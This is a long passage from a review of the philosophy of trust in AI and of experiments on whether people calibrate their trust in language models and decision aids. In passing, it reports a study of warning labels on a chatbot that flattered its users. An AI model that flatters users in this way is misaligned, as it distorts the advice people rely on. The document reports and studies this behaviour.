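Most arguments for this view start from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trusting other people from merely relying on them. Baier argued that someone who trusts depends on another person's goodwill towards her, not just on that person's habits or fears. For example, if someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, counting on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They rely on other people's fear of the guards, but they no longer trust those people.

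The difference between trust and reliance shows when something goes wrong. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Baier's first attempt at defining trust was "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

Both kinds of failure happened on the Royal Majesty. The GPS receiver stopped giving true positions, and the second officer told the master he had seen a buoy he never saw. The master could reasonably feel betrayed by the officer, but not by the receiver.

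Philosophers now commonly describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", often goodwill, commitment or responsibility, according to Durán and Pozzi's (2025) survey, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. A patient relies on a doctor's training, but he also expects her to act in his interest, and he may demand an explanation or an apology if she doesn't. A driver relies on a car too, but isn't entitled to an apology if it won't start. Durán and Pozzi consider it a figure of speech when people say they trust their cars.

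### Ryan's and Al's arguments

Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this distinction to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which said in its 2019 guidelines that the technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations around it. Ryan sorts theories of trust into three groups. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting from the evidence that they will do something, whatever their motive. Baier's affective account adds an expectation of goodwill. The normative account adds that they ought to do it and are answerable if they don't.

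All three accounts of trust require confidence in the other party, belief in their competence, and vulnerability to their actions. Ryan accepts that people can meet these conditions with AI, so AI fully satisfies the rational account, but he denies that the rational account describes trust at all.

One of Ryan's reasons is an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can rely on him but don't trust him, and he could disappoint them but not betray them. The rational account would say that they trust him. Ryan also borrows Onora O'Neill's argument that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgements about someone's reliability, but needn't agree on whether to trust him. People can also trust someone with a poor record, as they sometimes must to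 make peace with a former enemy.

Ryan argues that AI doesn't meet the conditions for trust in the other two accounts. Programmers can make a system imitate emotional reactions, but nothing matters to the system, so it can't be motivated by someone's dependence on it. It also isn't an appropriate target for blame. If a software fault caused a self-driving car to crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car had made its own decision. Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the phrase.

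The argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific or limited tasks. A mammogram program clearly qualifies, but a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor asks for a second opinion fits less well. Ryan's reasons may well apply to chatbots too, but showing this would require a separate argument.

In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al reaches the same conclusion by asking what trust is for. Drawing on the philosopher Karen Jones, Al points out that people depend on each other and that trust makes this less risky. If someone tells a friend a secret and says "I'm counting on you", a trustworthy friend has an extra reason to keep it. But trusting a car doesn't make it less likely to break down, and trusting YouTube's recommendations doesn't improve them. Trust therefore can't make it less risky for people to depend on AI.

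This view seems right about the mammogram program, which gives an image the same score whether or not the radiologist is counting on it. It is less obviously right about a chatbot, whose answer may change if a user types "I'm counting on you", although the chatbot may be responding only to the words and not to her dependence.

Al allows trust in dogs and institutions because both can respond to it. But he says that a hospital whose staff are indifferent to patients' trust is not trustworthy, even if its care is perfect. Many engineers would call that hospital trustworthy. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) says the most common idea in technical fields is that people should trust a system if a technical evaluation certifies that it reliably does what its designers intended. Some of the disagreement is therefore about which of these two meanings "trustworthy" should have.

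### The argument step by step

The sceptics' case can be written as an argument with a practical warning attached:

1. People can trust something only if it can have goodwill towards them, keep a commitment to them, or be responsible for what it does.
2. Present AI systems can do none of these things.
3. So people can't trust present AI systems. They can only rely on them.
4. Talking as if people could trust AI may draw responsibility away from those who make and use it.

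In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out the first three steps in a similar form but reject the conclusion. They quote Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group and called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". For a sceptic, calling a program untrustworthy is as much of a mistake as calling it trustworthy, because neither word applies to programs.

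### Does trust need goodwill or responsibility?

Several replies deny the first premise. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) asks which concept of trust would serve people best. He compares accounts that require the trusted party to be an agent with accounts that don't, such as Nguyen's view of trust as an unquestioning attitude. He judges them by how well they separate trust from reliance, explain how people act and cooperate, make sense of people's feelings when trust fails, and account for distrust.

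Viehoff finds neither kind of account of trust clearly better. Accounts on which only agents can be trusted pick out cases where depending on someone can motivate them. Accounts like Nguyen's pick out cases where a person has stopped checking, so Kant's neighbours would have trusted him once they no longer looked at their own clocks. Both differences matter in practice. The second matters more for an operator, since she can't motivate a decision aid by depending on it but can easily stop checking it.

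Viehoff's treatment of betrayal is less convincing. He points out that failures of trust between people don't always feel like betrayal. A teacher is only slightly annoyed when a student misses an online appointment, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels more than disappointment. He concludes that trust really involves the shock of a sudden reversal, which machines can also cause. But a collapsing shelf is also a shock, and sceptics use shelves as an example of mere reliance, so shock doesn't distinguish trust from reliance.

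Zanotti and colleagues propose two related concepts, one for trust between people and one for trust in AI. The concepts share a core, but trust in AI doesn't require the program to have motives. Zanotti and colleagues want "trustworthy" to cover the ethical choices people make when they design and use a system, which "reliable" leaves out. The threshold at which a mammogram program marks an area is one such choice, because a lower threshold finds more cancers but sends more healthy women for tests. A radiologist can know exactly how reliable the program is at each setting and still think the company chose the wrong one. A sceptic about trust in AI can accept all this and reply that the radiologist is judging the company rather than the program.

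*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"), a conference abstract, also divides trust into several kinds and agrees with the sceptics about the kinds that require feelings or motives. It allows an unquestioning attitude towards AI, provided the user is ready to suspend that attitude when signs of malfunction appear. This advice is sensible, but like Buechner's rule about broken machines, it doesn't help when an aid fails without any sign.

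### Does AI lack what trust needs?

Other replies accept that trust requires more than reliability, and argue that AI partly meets the further requirements. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, suggests that AI systems have "derived intentionality", meaning that their states are about things in the world because of the intentions of the people who design and use them. Chen thinks this may help to justify normative expectations of AI. He anticipates the objection that derived intentions are irrelevant to trust. This objection has some force, because a road sign also gets its meaning from people but has no goodwill toward drivers.

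Simion and Kelp (2023) give a more developed reply in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*. They consider goodwill too human a requirement and define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that a thing can have obligations because it has a function, whether or not it has desires. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there is a way it should beat, and a heart that doesn't beat that way is malfunctioning.

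Artefacts can get functions from two sources. A design function comes from the maker's intentions. An etiological function comes from a history in which things of that kind did something useful and people kept making them for that reason. A knife usually has both, since its maker meant it to cut and people still make knives because earlier ones cut well.

Simion and Kelp use the difference between a program's design function and its etiological function to solve a problem for Hawley's idea that trustworthiness consists in keeping commitments. If a program's commitments are whatever its designers built it to do, then a cancer program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours would keep all its commitments, and would be as trustworthy as one that finds them. Simion and Kelp count it as less trustworthy. Cancer programs continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours,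 so recognising tumours is their etiological function, which takes priority over the design function when the two conflict.

The account also explains why different systems need different qualities. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring program probably has to be explainable, since people refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. A complicated diagnostic program does not need to be very explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation.

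Critics objected that a system can fulfil its function perfectly and still do harm. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, might be excellent at keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply that such a system is trustworthy to keep people watching, and that this is the right result. Their reply is fair, but it means an operator has to ask what an aid's function is. If hospitals kept buying a mammogram program because it shortened the working day, its etiological function might be saving time, and it could fulfil that function while missing tumours.

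Kelp and Simion also dispute the test of betrayal. They argue that reliance involves predictive expectations, while trust involves normative ones. Because an AI's functions provide norms for it, people can have normative expectations of it, and in that sense it could betray them.

Simion and Kelp have shown how a program can fall short of a standard without having a mind. Sceptics can accept that and still say that blame needs someone who could answer for the failure. A doctor can use the norm for a heart to judge when it is working badly, but the norm doesn't make the heart responsible, and people don't resent it for beating irregularly.

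Donati (2024) is dissatisfied with both sides in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*. She argues that comparing AI to a shelf ignores the moral weight of what such systems do. For example, a robot surgeon could determine whether an operation goes ahead. She leaves open what should replace the comparison. The harm a system can do is certainly a reason to watch it more closely than a shelf, but other objects, such as badly built bridges, can also kill people.

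### Does the word shift responsibility?

Talking about trust in AI might lead people to blame the program when they should blame the company. This warning about responsibility doesn't depend on the rest of the argument, since such talk could misplace blame even if trust in AI makes sense, or be nonsense but do no harm.

Viehoff cites research by Malle and Ullman in which people who thought they could assess AI for trustworthiness were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't directly show whether they blamed the company behind the AI less. In Nickel's account of medical AI, as Viehoff summarises it, users can trust a diagnostic system, in the sense of expecting it to serve its purpose, while holding its designers responsible if it fails.

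Viehoff also thinks the sceptics' vocabulary has a drawback. If people can't trust AI, they can't distrust it either, and can only decline to rely on it. He wants people to be able to feel anger and suspicion towards technology they hardly understand and that large companies more or less force on them. Their distrust might also push designers to do better. A sceptic can reply that people should direct their distrust at the companies, which can respond to it. Viehoff admits that the effects of either vocabulary are hard to predict.

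### What changes for an operator

The sceptics use "reliance" both for acting on something and for the expectation behind the action. This makes it a poor replacement for "trust", because researchers who study decision aids need to distinguish the two. A programmer who accepts code that she doubts, for example, acts on it without expecting it to be right. "Confidence in the aid's reliability" is a better term for the expectation.

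Most claims about calibration still hold unchanged after this substitution. In the earlier example of a thousand cases, trust already meant an expectation about how often the aid would be right, so the results stay the same. Resolution and both kinds of specificity also carry over. Confidence can also be warranted or unwarranted, and a researcher can still test it by changing the aid and measuring again. Misuse and disuse describe behaviour, so those terms don't need to change.

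O'Neill's argument even supports the change. If people with the same evidence may reasonably differ in whom they trust, there is no single right level of that kind of trust. Calibration requires a right level, and judgements of reliability can have one.

Replacing "trust" with "confidence in its reliability" loses part of Lee and See's account, in which trust is partly a feeling. A radiologist might become uneasy about a program after one shocking miss, as Nguyen did about other drivers after his accident, and stop using it while still giving the right answer when asked how accurate it is. "Confidence in its reliability" describes her answer but not her unease. *Configuring ethical AI in healthcare* makes a related point against a sceptic about medical AI, citing sociological studies in which people's relations with technology are also emotional, playful and frustrating. Sceptics can accept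 that the feeling exists and affects behaviour, but say it is inappropriate towards a program.

Kelp and Simion think more is at stake, because people may be unwilling to rely on AI they don't trust, even when it diagnoses some cancers much better than doctors do. They conclude that a theory must allow for trustworthy AI. That doesn't quite follow. A patient who doubts the program's accuracy needs to see its record. If he worries that nobody will answer for a mistake, calling the program trustworthy won't reassure him, but a hospital that accepts liability might.

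Even without the word "trust", the operator still has to find out how reliable the aid is. Durán and Pozzi describe two approaches. One is transparency, which means revealing how the algorithm works. The other is computational reliabilism, in which people who may never understand the algorithm look for other signs of reliability, such as technical robustness and a good fit with established scientific practice. A radiologist usually has to leave both to experts.

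Blame, betrayal and apology are lost when trust is reduced to calibrated confidence. In the clearance example, an update lowered the share of cancers that the program found at the radiologist's clinic by about 3 percentage points. If she still expects the old rate, her confidence is too high by that much. Suppose the company knew that the update did worse on dense tissue and told her only that the overall result had improved. She could fairly feel betrayed by the company, blame it and ask for an apology. If a new scanner had caused the same fall, and nobody could have foreseen it, she would have no one to blame. Her confidence is too high by the same amount in both cases, so a measure of calibration gives the same result.

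A program can display the words "I'm sorry" after a missed tumour, but on the sceptics' view this isn't an apology, because the program isn't responsible for the miss. The message may still be useful if it adds that the program often misses tumours in dense tissue. That information gives the radiologist the same reason to lower her confidence in the program for those patients, whether or not the message includes "sorry".

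Fei Song's proposal in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) fits this division of labour, since it requires the technology to be reliable and the people involved to be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every machine in it is reliable and every person means well. Someone therefore also has to check how the network as a whole treats patients.

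Al holds both developers and users responsible when AI fails, so a radiologist who accepts a wrong result can't pass the blame to the program by saying she trusted it. She may be able to share the blame with a company that misled her about how well the program worked.

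## Evidence on whether operators distinguish good advice from bad

An operator whose trust is right on average may still follow an aid's bad advice and reject its good advice. Some experiments test resolution, which is whether people trust an aid more when it is right than when it is wrong. Others test functional specificity by using several aids or kinds of task, or temporal specificity by using an aid whose reliability changes. Most participants have been members of the public, not trained operators.

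### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested resolution with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models assign probabilities to their possible answers, but users normally see only the text. The experiments compared the models' probabilities with the confidence of people who had read the text.

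In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2. The others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

The calibration gap is the difference between the model's calibration error and the readers'. To calculate each error, Steyvers and colleagues grouped the answers by stated confidence, measured how far each group's average confidence was from its share of correct answers, and averaged these distances. For example, if readers give 100 answers a 90 percent chance of being correct and 60 are, the distance is 30 percentage points. If they give another 100 answers a 50 percent chance and 50 are correct, the distance is zero, so the calibration error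 is 15 points. Readers' calibration errors were much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' hidden confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on the trivia, while the readers' confidence had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60 on all three sets. The models' confidence contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers.

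The AUC measures roughly what Murphy called resolution, although it depends only on the order of the ratings. If ties count as half, the operator in the earlier example of a thousand cases who expected 80 percent accuracy in every case would score 0.5. The two operators who separated routine cases from unusual ones would both score about 0.83.

These results probably understate how well operators can judge advice in their own field, because most participants knew little about the subjects. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the questions were unusually hard for the models, which got only 50 to 63 percent right. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but their remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot.

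### Hedged wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of varying length that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The 179 participants were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with answers that gave no reasons.

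The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed in this subset. The calculation is sensible, but no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to take its expressions of doubt more seriously, or get used to them and stop noticing.

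Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how people respond when an AI expresses uncertainty. Their 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Impersonal expressions of uncertainty had a weaker effect.

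### Why an aid's confidence must be informative

A drop in agreement helps only if operators disagree mostly when the aid is wrong. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time and displays "80 percent confident" beside every recommendation doesn't help operators decide which ones to reject. For that, its confidence has to be lower on the cases it gets wrong.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) reports that, across published tests on factual questions, language models' confidence typically separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. That is well above chance, but the confidence levels of right and wrong answers still overlap a lot. In one of the paper's examples, a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5 percent. An operator who rejected all advice below some level of confidence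 would face the same trade-off.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants judged an AI system's moves in a cooperative board task, and they distinguished correct moves from wrong ones much better when the system's messages were hedged. With generic messages, they accepted 79 percent of the correct moves and 78 percent of the wrong ones. With hedged messages, they accepted 74 percent of the correct moves but only 36 percent of the wrong ones.

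Another group saw a version that developers could deploy, in which the model supplied its own hedges. These participants accepted 60 percent of the correct moves and 50 percent of the wrong ones. The hedges therefore made people more cautious about good moves as well as bad ones, and the gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 37 points to 10.

More detail about uncertainty isn't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

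| Uncertainty shown | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly improved resolution or final accuracy. Although shading individual words was meant to warn of uncertainty, it made people agree with the model more often overall. Since half the answers were wrong, the extra wrong answers people accepted roughly offset the extra correct ones.

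Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates were part of the problem, because language models are often overconfident even when wrong. They deliberately did not select answers for the quality of these estimates, so that the displays would resemble what current methods produce. The result is therefore a fair test of current methods, but it does not show what better estimates could do.

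Participants who saw the diagram of reasoning steps also seem to have used it in place of checking. They followed links on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web less. This saves time if the diagram's scores are accurate, but if they are too high, people are giving up an independent source for one that shares the model's mistakes. The Royal Majesty's officers similarly gave up an independent check when they plotted positions taken from the GPS.

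Even without a display, participants accepted far more correct answers than wrong ones. They could look things up, which Steyvers and colleagues' participants could not on the trivia questions. The experiments used different measures and questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that being able to check an answer may help people more than being told how sure the model is.

Confidence is even harder to interpret when an AI system carries out a task in many steps. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual measures miss many of the failures in these systems, which repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify results or ask for help. An operator could not tell from a single score at the end which of these decisions the system had got wrong.

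### General warnings and known limitations

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but the notice is the same for every answer, so at best it corrects the average level of trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested stronger labels on 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A banner saying only that the system was AI had no significant effect on how people saw it. Banners that disclosed the flattery lowered ratings of trust in the chatbot's performance by only about a tenth of a standard deviation and had a limited effect on how much its advice influenced people.

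In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about health information had a clearer effect on trust. Participants who read about the risks trusted language models less on every part of the questionnaire, but they were as confident as other participants that they knew when to rely on a model. If people are as poor at judging this as Steyvers and colleagues found, some of that confidence is misplaced.

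*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) examined whether more specific information helps. The 418 participants, chosen to represent the UK population, saw an AI program's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Each assessment came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a reliability score based on how familiar that kind of image was to the program, and a map of the areas of the image that most influenced the assessment. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy they found it and how accurate they thought it was.

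Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions. Three others saw two examples in which the program was confident, two in which it was not, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

Ventura and colleagues found that the choice of examples made no significant difference to the calibration of people's trust. Only the information about rotation and blurring had an effect, and only on ratings of individual cases. In those ratings, the group given this information differed from the group without examples on some but not all measures of calibration. Answers to a general trust questionnaire did not differ once the researchers adjusted for people's initial trust.

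The researchers also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but this is weak evidence that people can't learn from experience. Participants weren't told the correct diagnoses, so they couldn't find out which predictions had been wrong. The statistical models of how calibration changed over time also gave no reliable results.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encountered mattered more than anything they had read beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of images, and the sets explained on average about 31 percent of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust ratings for the cases were. Much of this could arise even if people ignored the images. If everyone rated their trust at 70 percent regardless of what they saw, they would be 10 points off on a set where the program was right 60 percent of the time, but only 3 points off on a set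 where it was right 73 percent of the time. Variation in the trust ratings themselves is a better guide. The sets explained about 6 percent of it, which suggests that people did respond to the cases, but only slightly.

### Explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing users a program's confidence in each prediction improved their trust calibration, while explaining the predictions had no noticeable effect. The program predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the explanations showed how much each fact about the person, such as age or occupation, contributed to the prediction. Such explanations might help people judge predictions if they look weaker when the program is wrong. For example, no fact may stand out when the program is unsure, and users could take that as a warning.

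Language models' explanations, written in ordinary prose, may persuade people more than they inform them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants accepted correct answers most often, about 75 percent of the time, when they saw either the model's reasoning or an argument for its answer. But accepting more correct answers does not show better judgment if people also accept more wrong ones. Only explanations that argued both for and against the answer led participants to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone.

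That result makes sense, since a reader who sees an argument for only one side has nothing to weigh it against. It also fits a finding by Kim and colleagues, which *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises. Explanations in general made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources they could check made them rely less on incorrect ones.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which neither explaining the AI's verdict nor explaining its uncertainty changed how confident participants were in their decisions. Participants were more confident when the advice was correct, but without an explanation their confidence averaged 5.86 on a seven-point scale for correct advice and 5.70 for incorrect advice. The difference is statistically detectable but would be of little use to anyone deciding which advice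 to follow.

### The operator's own accuracy

Even a good confidence display may not improve decisions. Doubtful advice is still worth following if the operator would be right less often on her own, so the right response to the same display can differ between operators.

Zhang and colleagues found that better calibrated trust did not by itself make decisions more accurate. In the first of two experiments, 72 online workers predicted people's incomes from eight facts about each person, using 1994 US census data. Some workers saw how many times out of ten an AI program was right about similar people. Some also saw the program's prediction, while others had to decide whether to hand the case to the program without seeing its prediction. Workers earned 5 cents for each correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

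Earlier experiments often used programs that performed far better than the participants, so anything that increased trust also improved the results. Zhang and colleagues instead trained their participants to perform about as well as the program. They suggest that participants may have had too little knowledge of their own to make up for the program's errors, which would explain why the results did not improve. This is plausible because participants learned from statistics taken from the same data used to train the program, so they probably found the same cases difficult.

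In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, participants chose the model's answer to the multiple-choice questions 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. Matching the model's wording to its confidence improved participants' judgement of the model but not their own answers; they could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one.

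Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to take the operator's accuracy into account. Since people often misjudge their own ability, they estimated it from behaviour, again with income predictions:

1. The participant makes predictions in a small number of cases.
2. A program infers the rules the participant seems to be using.
3. The participant corrects these rules.
4. For each new case, the program applies the rules to similar cases with known answers and calculates how often they would be right.

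The system then compared this figure with the AI's confidence. One version showed participants both numbers. The other two changed the procedure or the recommendation to encourage participants to think for themselves when they were more likely to be right, and to accept the AI's answer when the AI was more likely to be right.

In an experiment with 293 people, all three versions led to more appropriate trust than the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong, and they improved the joint decisions. This is good evidence that the comparison matters. But in the two versions that steer people, the system does much of the work of telling good advice from bad, so better decisions don't show that operators have learned to do it themselves. The method also needs cases with known answers that resemble the new one, and an operator facing an unusual problem may not have any.

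### One faulty aid among several

In experiments by Lee and Moray and by Muir and Moray, a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in others that worked independently. Later work on this separation of trust, called functional specificity, found the opposite. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, one more reliable than the other. If the less reliable aid affected people's trust in the better one, that would indicate system-wide trust rather than functional specificity, which the researchers call component-specific trust.

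Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that a 2010 experiment by Keller and Rice with the same kind of task supported system-wide trust. The aids were 100, 85 or 75 percent reliable, and an unreliable aid reduced trust in a perfect one. The participants' distrust was perhaps understandable, because there were only two gauges and the faulty aid made up half of the system. But the effect persisted in studies with four and eight gauges, where only one aid was ever unreliable. In the eight-gauge study, false alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did.

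Workload might explain why participants did not distinguish between the aids, since steering a drone leaves little attention for tracking each aid's record. It can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the study with four gauges had no other task. The type of machine may matter more. Lee and Moray's operators supervised controllers for different parts of a plant, while a row of similar gauges looks like one instrument. None of these experiments compared the two arrangements directly.

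Rice and colleagues then ran two surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight, and some of them read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people also trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and even video screens less. In the other, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and a faulty fuel warning light lowered their trust in its brakes and power steering. People who reported strong negative feelings about failing automation lost the most trust, but age, income and experience with automated devices did not predict the loss.

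The surveys are weaker evidence against functional specificity than they seem. A false alarm from the oxygen masks might mean that the airline neglects its aircraft, which would make some doubt about the landing gear reasonable. In the gauge experiments, participants could observe each aid's record, so ignoring the differences between the aids was more clearly a mistake.

The boundaries between functions are harder to see in a general-purpose language model, so people have to guess from a few results where else it will do well. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern the human generalization function. They collected examples of how people generalise from one question to another and found the pattern predictable. But when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the tasks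 people choose to give them.

A stronger model can make more errors in use if its success on hard problems leads people to trust it too much on easier ones. In a hypothetical example, a strong model solves a difficult calculus problem, so a user assumes it can also count the letters in words and gives it 100 counting questions. It gets 70 right. A weaker model fails the calculus problem, so the user gives it only the 20 easiest counting questions, and it gets 19 right. The strong model would beat the weak one on the full set, but in use it makes 30 errors and the weak one makes 1. Real models have had similar gaps in ability. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* notes that GPT-4o used to answer confidently that "strawberry" contains two Rs.

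The result concerns overtrust and the gauge experiments concern undertrust, but both errors come from treating performance in one area as evidence about another. This inference is reasonable when judging people, since someone who can do calculus can usually count letters. It fails for language models because they have a different pattern of strengths.

Some users report being more discriminating than this. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) draws on 192 people's accounts of false statements by language models. The errors generally led them to vary their trust with the context rather than distrust the models altogether. These accounts are self-reported, so they show that users have the idea of functional specificity, but not how well users apply it.

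### When an aid's capability changes

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, ran the classic test of temporal specificity with pilots using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle aircraft icing. Pilots usually know only how reliable an aid is overall, which doesn't tell them whether to follow it at a given moment. The researchers gave pilots a display that showed the system's confidence, continually updated, and how it had been changing. Pilots' trust was better calibrated with this display than with overall reliability information alone.

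A display of the aid's confidence can help a pilot become more careful as conditions change, before the aid gives bad advice. This works only if the displayed confidence falls when the aid becomes less reliable, and if the pilot notices. The Royal Majesty's officers missed their GPS receiver's warning.

When an aid's errors are the only sign that its advice is bad, people's reliance on it may change less than their trust in it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky situations. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, deliberately introduced errors and measured both trust and reliance afterwards. Participants' trust ratings fell modestly, and their reliance fell even less. Fike and colleagues describe this as overreliance that persisted despite the errors. However,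 an individual operator can still be right to rely on an aid that has got worse if it remains better than she is.

Most studies in the review measured what people said about AI or whether they meant to use it, and none formally compared reliance with the system's performance over time. The review was small by design, so it can't show how common such comparisons are in the wider literature.

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Bansal and colleagues on how software updates may lead people to accept or reject advice at the wrong times, even if the new version is more accurate overall. An operator who had learned where the old version failed would be applying outdated knowledge to the new one. This could happen with an update like the mammogram program's, which improved results on the company's test but worsened them on dense tissue.

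Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, designed an experiment to test resolution in Lee and See's original sense, by varying an aid's capability and measuring how much trust changes with it. Players sort shapes on a conveyor belt and decide how much of the work to hand to a robot. The robot can keep up with 20, 50 or 80 percent of the shapes, depending on the round. The game pauses after every 20 shapes so that players can report how much they trust the robot.

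The robot in this game misses some shapes but never sorts one wrongly. Players can easily see a missed shape, whereas an operator often can't tell bad advice from good until much later. The design could therefore show how people respond to a visible change in capability, which is probably the easiest kind to track.

### Paid volunteers and trained operators

Apart from McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, the participants in these experiments were mostly people recruited online or at universities. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs so that participants would not answer from their own knowledge. That is reasonable for a study of the public, but doctors would use that knowledge to catch the model's mistakes, so the low discrimination scores may not apply to them.

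But training doesn't guarantee better results, as the officers of the Royal Majesty showed. A half-hour experiment also can't reproduce the years of reliable service that seem to have kept them from checking their GPS. Rice and colleagues leave open whether trained pilots would lose trust in a whole aircraft after one fault, and whether their behaviour would match what they said.

Errors are also more frequent in experiments than in ordinary use. In the medical experiment, four of the eight answers were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious from the start. An operator whose aid is right 95 percent of the time would see about four errors in 80 cases, and by then she might have stopped looking for them. Experimenters use frequent errors because they need enough of them to measure, but their results therefore provide little evidence about how people catch rare ones.

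The stakes also differ from those in real work. Ventura and colleagues paid participants £7.20, plus a £1.50 bonus for the tenth who best estimated the program's accuracy. They acknowledge that such payments can't fully reproduce the motivation people have outside a study. A radiologist who could miss a cancer has far more reason to take care, but she also has other patients waiting, and the experiments don't show whether the higher stakes or the time pressure would affect her more.

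Records of real use avoid the artificial setting of experiments, but they are incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers in real conversations, points out that such records contain what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. A user who thanks the chatbot and leaves may have accepted the answer or may be about to check it elsewhere.

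## Whether to measure trust, reliance or the decision process

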